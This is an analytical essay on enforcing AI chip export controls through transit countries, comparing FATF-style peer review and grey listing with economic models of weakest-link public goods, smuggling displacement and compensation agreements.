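# Weakest-Link Problems in International Control of AI Chips, and Whether Peer Review Can Fix Them

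## How AI chips cross borders and how countries review one another

Export controls on AI chips are laws that let a government decide who abroad may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of some of the machines that make them. The purpose is to limit a rival's compute, meaning the processing power of the advanced AI chips it owns or rents.

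A buyer who cannot get a licence may still get compute through a third country. A trader there can lawfully buy controlled chips and send them to a buyer or country for which nobody held a licence, which is called diversion. Alternatively, a data centre there can keep the chips and rent out their processing power over the internet. In both cases the third country is a transit country. The controls therefore depend on enforcement by governments that did not write them and whose firms may profit from the trade.

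Governments faced much the same problem earlier in banking, where criminals move illicit money through whichever country has the weakest checks. In 1989, governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members inspect one another's laws and publicly list the countries that fall short. Whether something similar could support chip controls depends on how chips cross borders and how FATF's reviews work in practice.

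### From the design to the data centre

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, a chip that went on sale in 2022, depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs the chip in California and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of machines this advanced. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment in the factory. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung stack memory chips so that they can supply the processor with data quickly. In Taiwan, TSMC then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Taiwanese assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the server in Taiwan or in plants abroad, such as those in Mexico. The finished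 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet.

Up to this point, a handful of firms do nearly all the work, but after it the chips can take different routes. A server brand such as Dell or Supermicro may sell a server directly to a large cloud company, or to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller, who sells it to the operator of a data centre in Malaysia. A supplier state, one whose firms design or make the chips or the equipment used to produce them, can withhold its products at the start of this chain. It has much less control over a server that has already been sold twice.

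Even the supplier states find it hard to act together. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key equipment in 2023, but some in Tokyo feared that this would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. Transit countries are probably harder to coordinate than these few close allies, because there are more of them and many have no dispute with China.

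### Licences, declarations and inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the American controls. Whether a sale needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips, the test of the item rests largely on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

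The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its main threshold at 4,800. Under those rules, exporting an H100 to China required a licence. Exporting one to Malaysia generally did not, if the buyer was not a Chinese-headquartered company and the seller did not know that the chip would be shipped onward. The first export of a diverted chip can therefore be legal.

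The next leg is a re-export, in which goods still subject to US rules move from one foreign country to another. The licence requirement stays with the chip, so a Malaysian reseller who sends it to China without a licence breaks US law even if no American takes part. The rules also cover a sale to a forbidden user inside the same country.

The customs declaration filed at each border gives the type of goods, their value, their destination and the recipient. It is a weak check on AI chip shipments because the six-digit tariff codes that countries share do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and because it relies on what the trader chooses to write. An officer cannot tell that a declaration is false without a tip or opening the crate.

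End-use checks go further because officials visit the buyer, either before granting a licence or after delivery, to see whether the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork. American officials need the host government's cooperation to do this abroad. A check also only shows where the chips are at the time of the visit, and the servers can be moved later the same day.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States. The rule has two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, the rule must cover the chip's destination and recipient. Practically every advanced chip factory relies on American tools, so the first condition nearly always holds, and a sale from Taiwan to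 China then needs an American licence just as a sale from California would.

The rule gives the US government jurisdiction, but not the power to inspect shipments abroad. A customs officer in Malaysia enforces Malaysian law. The US government can prosecute people it can arrest, fine companies that do business in America, and bar a foreign firm from buying American goods. It has to ask the local government to seize goods at a foreign port or search a foreign warehouse.

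Renting raises a different legal problem because only data crosses the border. American export law was built around the movement of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of a computation. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. It similarly decided that letting a foreigner use software remotely on an American server was not an export, so long as he could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A company in China could therefore lawfully rent the same chips that no one could lawfully ship to it. BIS narrowed this gap with a rule in November 2026. Policing rentals still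 requires someone to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, because customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

Suppose American, Taiwanese and Dutch officials examine every sale carefully, while one country further along the route seldom opens a crate and never questions data centre operators. The other countries' diligence may be worth very little if buyers can switch to the lax country without added expense or delay. If that route is slow or expensive, or can carry only a few chips, the others' efforts still have some effect. The floor is the level of enforcement in the least diligent country that matters to the control, and the practical question is what outsiders can do to raise it.

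### How FATF reviews a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the same concern about money laundering and terrorist financing. Its *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes safeguards against them as "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures". FATF responds with peer reviews, which it calls mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries assess a country's laws and enforcement against an agreed standard. FATF has 40 members, and nine regional bodies modeled on it conduct the reviews in much of the rest of the world.

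The standard consists of 40 recommendations. *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (Maslen, 2023) summarises them as requiring a country to identify its risks, act against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, impose preventive duties on its financial sector, give its authorities adequate powers, make it possible to find out who really owns a company, and cooperate with other states.

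The procedures for FATF's current round divide an evaluation into two components (FATF, 2022). Technical compliance concerns whether the necessary laws, powers and institutions exist. Effectiveness concerns whether the system produces results such as investigations, convictions and confiscated money. Assessors grade technical compliance separately for each of the 40 recommendations, from compliant down to non-compliant, and effectiveness on 11 "immediate outcomes", from high down to low. The separation matters because a country could make the unlicensed re-export of AI chips a serious crime without ever bringing a case. FATF's then president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said in February 2026 that it looks "not just at laws and policies on paper" but at whether governments imprison criminals and take their assets, as ACAMS's *FATF gray lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026) reported.

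Before visiting the country, assessors study its risks, review its laws and take a first look at the evidence on effectiveness. After the visit, they write two drafts of a report, submit the text to a check for consistency with other evaluations, and meet the country's officials face to face to discuss the points in dispute. The plenary, FATF's decision-making assembly, then debates and adopts the report. Throughout, the country has to show that its system is effective, so a government that keeps no records of its prosecutions cannot expect the benefit of the doubt.

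Under its procedures, FATF plans to consider two or three reports at each of its three plenaries a year, so it evaluates perhaps six to nine countries annually. Earlier rounds of evaluations took ten years on average, but FATF plans to complete the current one in six. Each country now also receives a roadmap of key actions after its evaluation, with deadlines for completing them (FATF 2026).

### Onto the list and off it

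Bad results send a country to a further stage, under FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. In the previous round of evaluations any one of these was enough:

- one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations;
- one of the two lowest grades on three or more of six core recommendations, which cover the criminal offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions;
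- a low or moderate grade on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- a low grade on six or more of the 11 outcomes.

A country could therefore fail on either its statutes or its results alone. It also came under review if it refused to take part in a regional body or to allow timely publication of an evaluation, and a member could nominate a country for review because of a specific threat. Maslen noted in 2023 that FATF expected to revise the process for the new round.

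A country that enters the process because of its evaluation has a year under observation to fix the faults. If it makes too little progress, a regional panel of experts, the Joint Group, drafts an action plan in consultation with the government. Once the government commits to the plan at a high political level, FATF adds the country to the grey list, formally the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Nigeria's 2023 plan, as Maslen describes it, required the country to finish its risk assessment, give its authorities timely access to information on company ownership, and show that its financial intelligence unit was passing on more intelligence.

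The country reports regularly to the Joint Group. When it has completed the plan, experts visit to confirm that the reforms work and will last, and the plenary then decides whether to remove it from the list. The plenary takes every decision to list or remove a country by consensus (FATF, 2025), so in principle a few determined members can hold up either. Removal typically comes two to five years after listing, according to Maslen, but a country can be listed again. Uganda left the list in November 2017 and was back on it in February 2020.

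By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had since made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Those 85 satisfied FATF, but some might have reformed anyway.

In October 2024, FATF also changed which countries it reviews first (FATF 2024). Among countries with sufficiently bad results, it now prioritizes FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries with financial-sector assets above 10 billion dollars, a threshold raised from 5 billion. The least developed countries stay out of active review unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, in which case they may get two years of observation instead of one. FATF expected the change to halve the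 number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. A small, poor country with weak laws is now less likely to be listed than a rich one with the same grades, on the reasoning that much less money passes through it.

FATF's latest plenary, on 28–30 October 2026, cut the grey list from 22 to 18. According to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none. Removing those four from the June list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) leaves Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. FATF warned Vietnam, whose deadlines for all ten items in its plan had passed in May 2025, that it will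 consider further steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027. The plenary also launched a special review of countries with significant activity in virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, with the first results due in June 2027.

Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on FATF's black list of high-risk countries. FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply enhanced checks to customers and transactions linked to Myanmar.

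### Who reacts

FATF imposes no sanctions on a grey-listed country, and it asks banks only to consider the listing when they judge risk, not to apply enhanced checks. Any penalty comes from others, such as banks, which may charge more for transactions with the country or drop its customers. Maslen adds that foreign aid may fall. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October plenary, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies. The European Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself, and European banks must take extra care with customers from those countries.

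These reactions can change without any decision by FATF. Britain used to require enhanced checks on customers from a broader class of "high risk third countries". Since 30 June 2026, a FATF listing requires these checks only if the country is on the black list (HM Treasury, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, 2026). A London bank with a client in Vietnam must now decide for itself whether the risk warrants the extra checks.

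## The theory of public goods set by the lowest contribution

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. For governments that want to keep advanced chips from a rival, success in doing so is a public good. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed, as when neighbours pay into a fund for street lights. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under his weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. Under his best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough.

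Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Jack Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest-link rule, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so any money spent on a higher one is wasted.

The weakest-link rule reduces the temptation to free-ride. Someone who pays nothing into the street-light fund still walks home under the lights, but an islander who builds nothing is flooded along with his neighbours. Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall short of the ideal amount by much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. This result would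 be encouraging for chip controls, but it depends on the islanders wanting dykes of roughly the same height.

### Why countries match the lowest effort

Let e_i be the effort that country i puts into enforcement, and let m be the lowest effort of any country. Then:

payoff of country i = B_i(m) − c_i × e_i

B_i(m) is country i's benefit from a floor of m. This benefit grows by less with each unit added to the floor. The country bears a cost of c_i for each unit of its own effort, including any above the floor.

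Each country matches the lowest effort among its partners, up to its own preferred effort, which is the level it would choose if it knew that all the others would match it. At that level, one more unit of the floor is worth exactly c_i to the country. Suppose the lowest effort among its partners is 4. Going from 4 to 5 would cost the country another c_i without raising the floor, so it never goes above 4. Dropping to 3 would save c_i but lower the floor for everyone, including itself, so it does this only if the fourth unit is worth less to it than c_i.

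An equilibrium is a set of efforts from which no country can gain by changing its own effort alone. Since no country exceeds the lowest effort or its own preferred effort, all countries must make the same effort in equilibrium, and that effort cannot be higher than the lowest preferred effort in the group. Any common effort from zero up to that limit is an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove this for a wide class of preferences. The equilibria are also Pareto-ranked, meaning every country is better off in a higher one than in a lower one. Below the limit, each country is still short of its preferred effort, so it would gain if all countries made a further unit of effort.

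The lowest contribution can therefore be small because countries mistrust each other, with each willing to do more but none expecting the others to. It can also be small because one country prefers to do little, either because it gains little from the controls or because enforcement is expensive for it.

Mistrust can keep countries from contributing even when they agree completely. In a textbook example that Brooks reproduces, two players can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. Contributing is worthwhile if each thinks the other more likely than not to contribute. Suppose instead that there are eight countries, and each receives 2 only if all eight pay. If each is 90% confident in every one of the others independently, the chance that all seven will pay is about 48%, so the sensible choice is to pay nothing. Exchanging promises or publishing inspection results could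 solve this problem, because each country wants to contribute once it is sure of the rest. Such assurance has no effect on a country that prefers a low level of effort, which may not want to match its partners even if it is certain they will do more.

### Three countries with different preferences

Suppose each of three countries has a cost of 2 per unit of effort and a benefit of B_i(m) = b_i × m − m²/2, where m is the lowest effort among the three. The value of b_i is 10 for a supplier state, 7 for its ally and 3 for a transit country. Each country's preferred effort is then b_i − 2.

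| Country | Preferred effort | Payoff if all make an effort of 1 | Payoff if all make an effort of 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier state | 8 | 7.5 | 27.5 | +20 |
| Ally | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | +8 |
| Transit country | 1 | 0.5 | −7.5 | −8 |

If the three countries start at zero because they mistrust each other, assurance can raise their efforts to 1, which leaves them better off by 12.5 in total and none of them worse off. It cannot raise their efforts further. Even if a transit country is certain that the other two will make an effort of 5, it gets 0.5 by staying at 1 and −7.5 by matching them, so it stays at 1.

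Hirshleifer (1985) compared the range between two parties' preferred levels to a contract curve, along which one party can gain only at the other's expense, in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a later correction to one of his diagrams. The efficient level lies somewhere inside that range. For these three countries, the total payoff is highest at an effort of about 4.7, which is close to 5, the most that the ally will do willingly.

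Raising the floor from 1 to 5 gives the supplier state and the ally a joint gain of 28 and leaves the transit country 8 worse off. The first two can offer the transit country slightly more than 8 on condition that it makes an effort of 5, and keep almost 20 between them. A penalty slightly above 8 for falling short would have the same effect on its effort. The total gain would still be 20, but the transit country would bear its loss of 8.

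Both the payment and the penalty depend on someone being able to tell an effort of 5 from an effort of 1. If inspectors notice a shortfall only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 16. If they never notice, the transit country can take the money without increasing its effort.

A subsidy that rises with effort is more expensive. Suppose the other two pay the transit country a fixed amount for each unit the floor rises above 1. To bring its preferred effort up to 5, they have to pay 4 per unit, or 16 altogether. The step from 1 to 2 costs the transit country only 0.5, while the step from 4 to 5 costs it 3.5, so a flat rate high enough for the last step overpays for the earlier ones. The subsidy also leaves the lower equilibria in place, because the transit country will now match its partners at any effort up to 5, including 2 if that is all they do.

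A country's low effort alone doesn't show why its effort is low. A transit country might value the controls as much as the ally does, with b = 7, but have a customs service so short of staff and equipment that each unit of effort costs it 6. Its preferred effort would also be 1, and an effort of 5 would also leave it at −7.5. Yet training and equipment that cut its unit cost to 2 would raise its preferred effort to 5 without any threat or bribe. The same help would do much less for the original transit country, with b = 3. Even if enforcement cost it nothing, it would stop at an effort of 3, because raising the floor further would in itself make it worse off. This result follows from the formula, but it isn't absurd for a country whose traders depend on re-exports.

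The example also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs. In practice the supplier state does not know that the transit country's cost is 8, and the transit country has an incentive to claim it is 15. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link good whose contributors know only their own costs. They find that there are still several equilibria and that even the best is inefficient.

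### When the others' effort still counts

In few real problems is the outcome set exactly by the lowest contribution, and Brooks finds that most of the standard examples do not fit. Wartime convoys did not always move at the speed of the slowest ship, because they would leave behind a ship with engine trouble. The *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because it was fast enough to avoid submarines. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

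He also finds a flaw in the island story. An islander who wants more protection than his neighbour can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. If two people split a square island equally, he then has to build a dyke three times as long as one side of the island, instead of twice as long. Together they build five lengths, where four would have been enough had they cooperated. Cooperation is still worth something, but it saves only the cost of the inner dyke.

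A supplier state can refuse to license any sales to the transit country. It loses the lawful business there, but the rest of the control no longer depends on that country's customs officers, at least until the traders move to a neighboring country. This option limits what the supplier state should pay for cooperation. If cutting the country off costs it 5 in lost sales, it won't pay 8 for better enforcement. The possibility of being cut off also gives the transit country something to lose. The option is much weaker when the supplier state would have to cut off many countries, or one that buys a great deal.

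Chip controls are probably what economists call weaker-link goods, because routing chips through a lax country can be slow or limited in capacity. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses the term for the prevention of biological invasions, where effort above the lowest level still brings some benefit, but progressively less. Hirshleifer described such an intermediate class by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving them declining weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary sum, while giving the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and the rest 0 gives the pure weakest link.

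One might expect this to make things easier, since no single country can ruin everything. Richard Cornes took up such goods in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley later developed his analysis with a formula for the total:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + β_n g_n^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here each g is a country's contribution and each β its weight. When ρ and all the weights are 1, G is the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution. They show that a weaker-link good has a single equilibrium under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences, so countries cannot get stuck in a worse one through mistrust. But as the good approaches a pure weakest link, that equilibrium settles below the best of the weakest-link equilibria, and it settles lower when there are more countries.

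In one of their cases, a country's payoff is its private consumption multiplied by the public good. Suppose each country has an income of 12. In the best equilibrium of the pure weakest-link game, each contributes 6, however many countries there are. In the limit of the weaker-link game, each contributes 4 if there are two countries, 3 if there are three, and 1 if there are eleven. Contributions are lower because countries free-ride when others' effort can partly make up for their own. If one of n countries cuts back by one unit, the public good falls by only about 1/n of a unit, so each country cuts back. On Hirshleifer's island, cutting back by a unit lowers everybody's protection by a full unit, which discouraged people from doing it.

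The limiting result holds for identical countries and this particular formula, so its direction matters for chip controls, but its exact numbers should not be carried over. If other countries' diligence partly covers for a lax one, the world is safer from any single failure, but a government can also tell itself that its own slackness does little harm. Cornes and Hartley add that experiments have not supported the idea that groups simply pick the best equilibrium.

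### Giving money or giving help

A country could pay the transit country purely out of self-interest. Simon Vicary argued in 1990 that, for weakest-link goods in general, a donor may give only because raising the lowest contribution benefits the donor too. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) works out when a donor would do so, in a model of two countries with the same tastes but different wealth.

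In a numerical example of their model, two countries have 120 between them, and each wants to spend up to half of what it has on the public good. The poor country has 30 and contributes 15. The rich country has 90 but also contributes 15, because giving more than the poor country would not increase the public good. If the rich country now gives the poor one 10 without conditions, the poor country has 40 and contributes 20. The rich country matches this and has 60 left to consume instead of 75, but the increase in the public good more than makes up for the loss, so both countries are better off.

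If the rich country instead spends the 10 directly on the poor country's enforcement, the poor country cuts its own spending from 15 to 10. The total is again 20, and both countries end up exactly where the gift of money would have left them, a result economists call neutrality. When officials pay for another country's customs scanners, the government there may move its own money out of customs, so the aid in effect pays for something else.

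The result changes at both ends of the range. If the poor country has more than a third of the total wealth, the rich one gains nothing by giving either money or help in kind. If it has less than about 18%, help in kind raises the floor further than money does. With wealth of 108 and 12, for example, a gift of money produces a floor of 20, while help in kind produces one of 27. Under help in kind, the poor country keeps its 12 and contributes nothing, and the rich one pays for the contributions in both countries. In this case the rich country prefers to give help in kind, but the poor country would rather have the money.

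In 2002, Vicary and Todd Sandler modelled countries that differ in how cheaply they can provide the good. According to Lei and colleagues, they found that giving money can leave both sides better off than giving help in kind when donor and recipient are equally efficient. The case for money is stronger if the recipient can do the work more cheaply. A Malaysian inspector costs less than an American one posted to Malaysia and probably knows the port better, which favours money. But the supplier state can provide technical knowledge of chips and servers more cheaply.

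These models fit chip controls only in part. Unconditional money works in them because the recipient is poor and wants more of the public good as it gets richer. In the three-country example, where preferences do not depend on income, an unconditional gift of 100 would leave the transit country's preferred effort at 1. A wealthy trading hub is more like that transit country, and only a conditional payment would raise its effort. Sovereignty also limits the case for help in kind. The rich country in the model can build the poor one's dyke by itself, but American officials are not free to do another country's enforcement work on its territory.

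### Which agreements would last

The three countries could sign an agreement in which the gainers compensate the loser. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study which such agreements would survive with nobody to enforce them. Their 2016 working-paper version includes measures against money laundering among its main examples. In its model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that gives them the highest total payoff, and each outsider chooses its own effort. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

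Countries with identical preferences do not need an agreement, since they already want the same minimum contribution. When preferences differ, an agreement without payments between countries fails because it can raise the minimum only by including the least willing country, which would be better off outside. Caparrós and Finus prove that with payments, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the minimum and leaves every country better off than it would be with no agreement.

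The agreement may be fragile. If the supplier state, the ally and the transit country all join, they choose an effort of about 4.7. The transit country would get −6.2, against 0.5 if it left, so the others have to pay it at least 6.7 to stay. Staying is worth less than 0.1 to the ally, because the other two would still choose 4.5 without it. The supplier state would lose 6.9 by leaving, because the other two would drop to 3. The ally and the supplier state are together willing to pay about 7.0, so the agreement holds with 0.3 to spare.

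A government deciding whether to keep paying considers what would happen if it stopped while the others continued. On that comparison, almost the entire bill falls on the supplier state. The payment looked easy in the earlier sums, where 28 covered 8 more than three times over, because they compared the higher floor with no cooperation at all.

The amount of slack depends on how preferences are distributed. The table below applies the same test to two other groups of countries with the same average preferred effort.

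| Preferred efforts | Floor without an agreement | Total gain from full agreement | Left over once each country gets what it could have by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 and 1 | 1 | 20.2 | 0.3 |
| 10, 2 and 2 | 2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 6.5, 6.5 and 1 | 1 | 20.2 | −2.5 |

One very keen country can easily hold together an agreement with several mildly reluctant ones, because it knows that nobody else will take over if it stops paying. Two equally keen countries cannot keep all three countries in the agreement, because each would rather the other paid. Caparrós and Finus find more generally that agreements tend to be more stable when most countries want modest levels and one or a few want much more. They also find that agreements tend to gain less in the cases where they are stable, as in the second row.

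For chip controls, the United States is the obvious candidate for the very keen country. But one transit country may be far less willing than the rest, which would make an agreement more valuable and harder to sustain. Adding a country can also make an agreement more stable. Caparrós and Finus give an example in which four countries can sustain an agreement that three of them could not, because the fourth has a strong enough interest to pay.

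The main results assume that members always reach the best equilibrium open to them, which removes mistrust from the problem, and that each member makes the effort it has promised. They also assume that when one country leaves, the others carry on together. A threat to abandon the agreement altogether would, if credible, give the paying countries a stronger reason to stay than this mild response does.

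A penalty could replace the payments. If the transit country expected to lose more than 6.7 by staying out, it would join without compensation. Joining would still leave it worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement, so the penalty would have to apply to countries that never signed anything. Somebody would also have to impose it, and the supplier state and the ally would each prefer the other to bear the lost trade and the diplomatic trouble. FATF partly avoids this problem because much of the harm from a listing comes from banks protecting themselves. A list of countries with weak chip enforcement would need someone with a similar reason to act on it.

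## When a smuggler looks for the weakest country

Unlike the sea around Hirshleifer's island, a smuggler can choose his target. He compares countries before he ships anything, and if one starts opening crates, he can move to another. Economists call this shift to a new country or method displacement. The laxest country matters more when smugglers look for it, but making it stricter may achieve little if the next laxest is almost as convenient.

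### An attacker with a choice of targets

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who has to hold every front and an attacker who needs to win only one. Both sides choose at the same moment how much to spend on each front, and a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spent there. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the model and prove that it has a single equilibrium. Provided that success is worth enough to the defender for him always to fight, his chance of holding all n fronts is:

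(v_D / (v_D + v_A))^n

In one of the cases that Kovenock and colleagues tested in the laboratory, success is worth 200 to the defender (v_D) and 40 to the attacker (v_A), and there are four fronts. In equilibrium the defender spends about 16 on each front and the attacker about 3. The defender has an 83% chance of holding any one front, but only a 48% chance of holding all four. After paying for his defences, he gains 32 on average, compared with 139 with a single front. With six fronts he gains nothing, and with more than six he sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

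This result is less bleak for chip controls than it seems, because the model assumes that losing one front means losing everything. Chowdhury et al. (2016) apply the same rule to intelligence agencies facing terrorist groups, where a single successful attack is a defeat. One smuggled server is hardly a defeat, because large-scale AI development often requires thousands of specialised chips, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The number of chips that get through therefore matters more than whether any do. The model also assumes that one defender pays for every front, whereas each government pays for its own customs service.

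In equilibrium, the attacker spreads his effort over all the fronts, but real people may not. When Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play the game with four targets, the attackers went for one target or none more than half of the time, and for all four less than a quarter of the time. Unlike smugglers, the students didn't risk prison or a seized cargo, but a smuggler who needs only one way in may well concentrate his effort too.

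In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) model defenders who decide separately. Two airlines each choose whether to screen the bags they load, at a cost of 185. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own luggage. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb arrives in a bag transferred from it. Screening saves an airline an expected 200 if the other also screens, which is worth the cost, but only 180 if the other doesn't, because a transferred bomb might have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and they may both go unprotected simply because each doubts the other will screen.

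Those risks are fixed, as if the bombs arrived at random. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, let the attacker respond to screening, so an airline that doesn't screen becomes a likelier target as more of the others do. Heal and Kunreuther presume that the bombers of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 sent their bag from Malta because they thought security was weak there. In this model, displacing the risk generally helps, because the airlines left exposed have more reason to screen and a few airlines can more easily tip the rest into screening.

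It may do the opposite for chips. An airline that attracts bombers loses planes, while a country that attracts smugglers gains customers.

Displacement also requires the attacker to know where the defences are. Kunreuther and Heal compare a burglar alarm advertised by a sign outside the house with a silent one connected to the police station. If a burglar picks at random among four identical houses, each has a one in four chance of a break-in. If one owner puts up a sign, the chance for each of the others rises to one in three. A silent alarm doesn't push the burglar towards any particular house, and it may deter him from the whole neighbourhood. The chip equivalent would be unannounced inspections at ports in several countries, but each country would pay for a deterrent that mostly benefits the others.

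### Four routes to the same buyer

Suppose a buyer wants 50,000 chips that he cannot legally import, and can get them through any of four transit countries. The routes add 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% to the price of a chip. These mark-ups pay for shell companies, false paperwork, extra freight and lost cargo. If customs officers seize one shipment in five, the smuggler has to buy 1.25 chips for every one that arrives, which by itself adds 25%. Stricter enforcement therefore raises the mark-up.

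If each route can carry any number of chips, the smuggler sends them all by the cheapest and pays 10%. If extra enforcement raises the cost of that route to 40%, he switches to the route through the second-weakest country and pays 15%. The remaining 25 percentage points of the increase add nothing to his cost.

Now suppose each route can carry only 20,000 chips. The smuggler fills the two cheapest and sends the last 10,000 by a route that costs 30%, so his average cost is 16%. Closing the cheapest route moves 20,000 chips to more expensive routes and raises the average to 26%.

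| Change in enforcement | Average mark-up, unlimited capacity | Average mark-up, 20,000 chips per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16% |
| 10% route raised to 40% | 15% | 26% |
| 15% route raised to 40% | 10% | 24% |
| Both raised to 40% | 30% | 36% |

With unlimited capacity, the country on the 15% route adds nothing by acting alone, the country on the 10% route adds 5 points, and together they add 20. Each therefore has little reason to start unless it expects the other to follow. With limited capacity, they add 8 and 10 points alone and 20 together, so most of what each contributes doesn't depend on the other.

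The control now behaves partly like a sum. Adding one point to a route's mark-up raises the average by that route's share of the traffic, which is 0.4 of a point for each of the two cheapest routes, 0.2 for the third and nothing for the fourth. The weights decline as routes get more expensive, as they do in a weaker-link good. If the authorities close the two cheapest routes, only 40,000 chips can get through at any price.

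Adding countries can make matters worse in the unlimited case. A fifth route at 8% would lower the smuggler's cost to 8%, while a fifth at 50% would make no difference. Varian concludes in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members, because any newcomer may be the weakest.

The main limit on a smuggling route may be how many chips a country's companies can order before someone asks why they need so many. Freight is probably not the limit, because 50,000 H100s, at eight chips and 130 kilograms per server, weigh about 800 tonnes, or roughly eight loads for a large cargo aircraft. The limit on orders loosens as a country builds real data centres, because a large false order stands out less among large genuine ones. Chip control may therefore look like a sum in the months after a government closes a route, and more like a weakest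 link a few years later.

### When a transit country profits

The mark-ups so far cover only the cost of running each route. If independent traders run the routes and capacity is unlimited, those on the 10% route can charge just under 15% without losing the customer. On 50,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each, the extra five points are worth nearly 75 million dollars. If their government shuts them down, the traders on the 15% route can charge just under 30% and earn nearly 225 million dollars above their costs. The country on the 15% route, which had none of this business before, then has a reason to protect it.

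*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) analyses the same effect among countries that help foreigners hide capital from tax. In its model, a high-tax country can pay two havens to stop. Once one closes, the other faces less competition and earns higher profits, so it demands more money to stop. The high-tax country pays less if it makes a joint offer that pays neither haven unless both accept. If it approaches them one by one, it does better to start with the larger haven. A country that takes this approach may never close all the havens, and closing only some may leave it worse off than closing none.

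In the chip example, a supplier state that compensates each country for what its traders are earning at the time would pay the first country $75 million and then the second $225 million. Under a joint offer, it would pay only slightly more than $75 million in total, because the second country's traders are still earning nothing when that country decides. But the supplier state would have to convince both countries that it will pay neither if one refuses. A penalty would likewise have to be larger for the second country after the first has closed.

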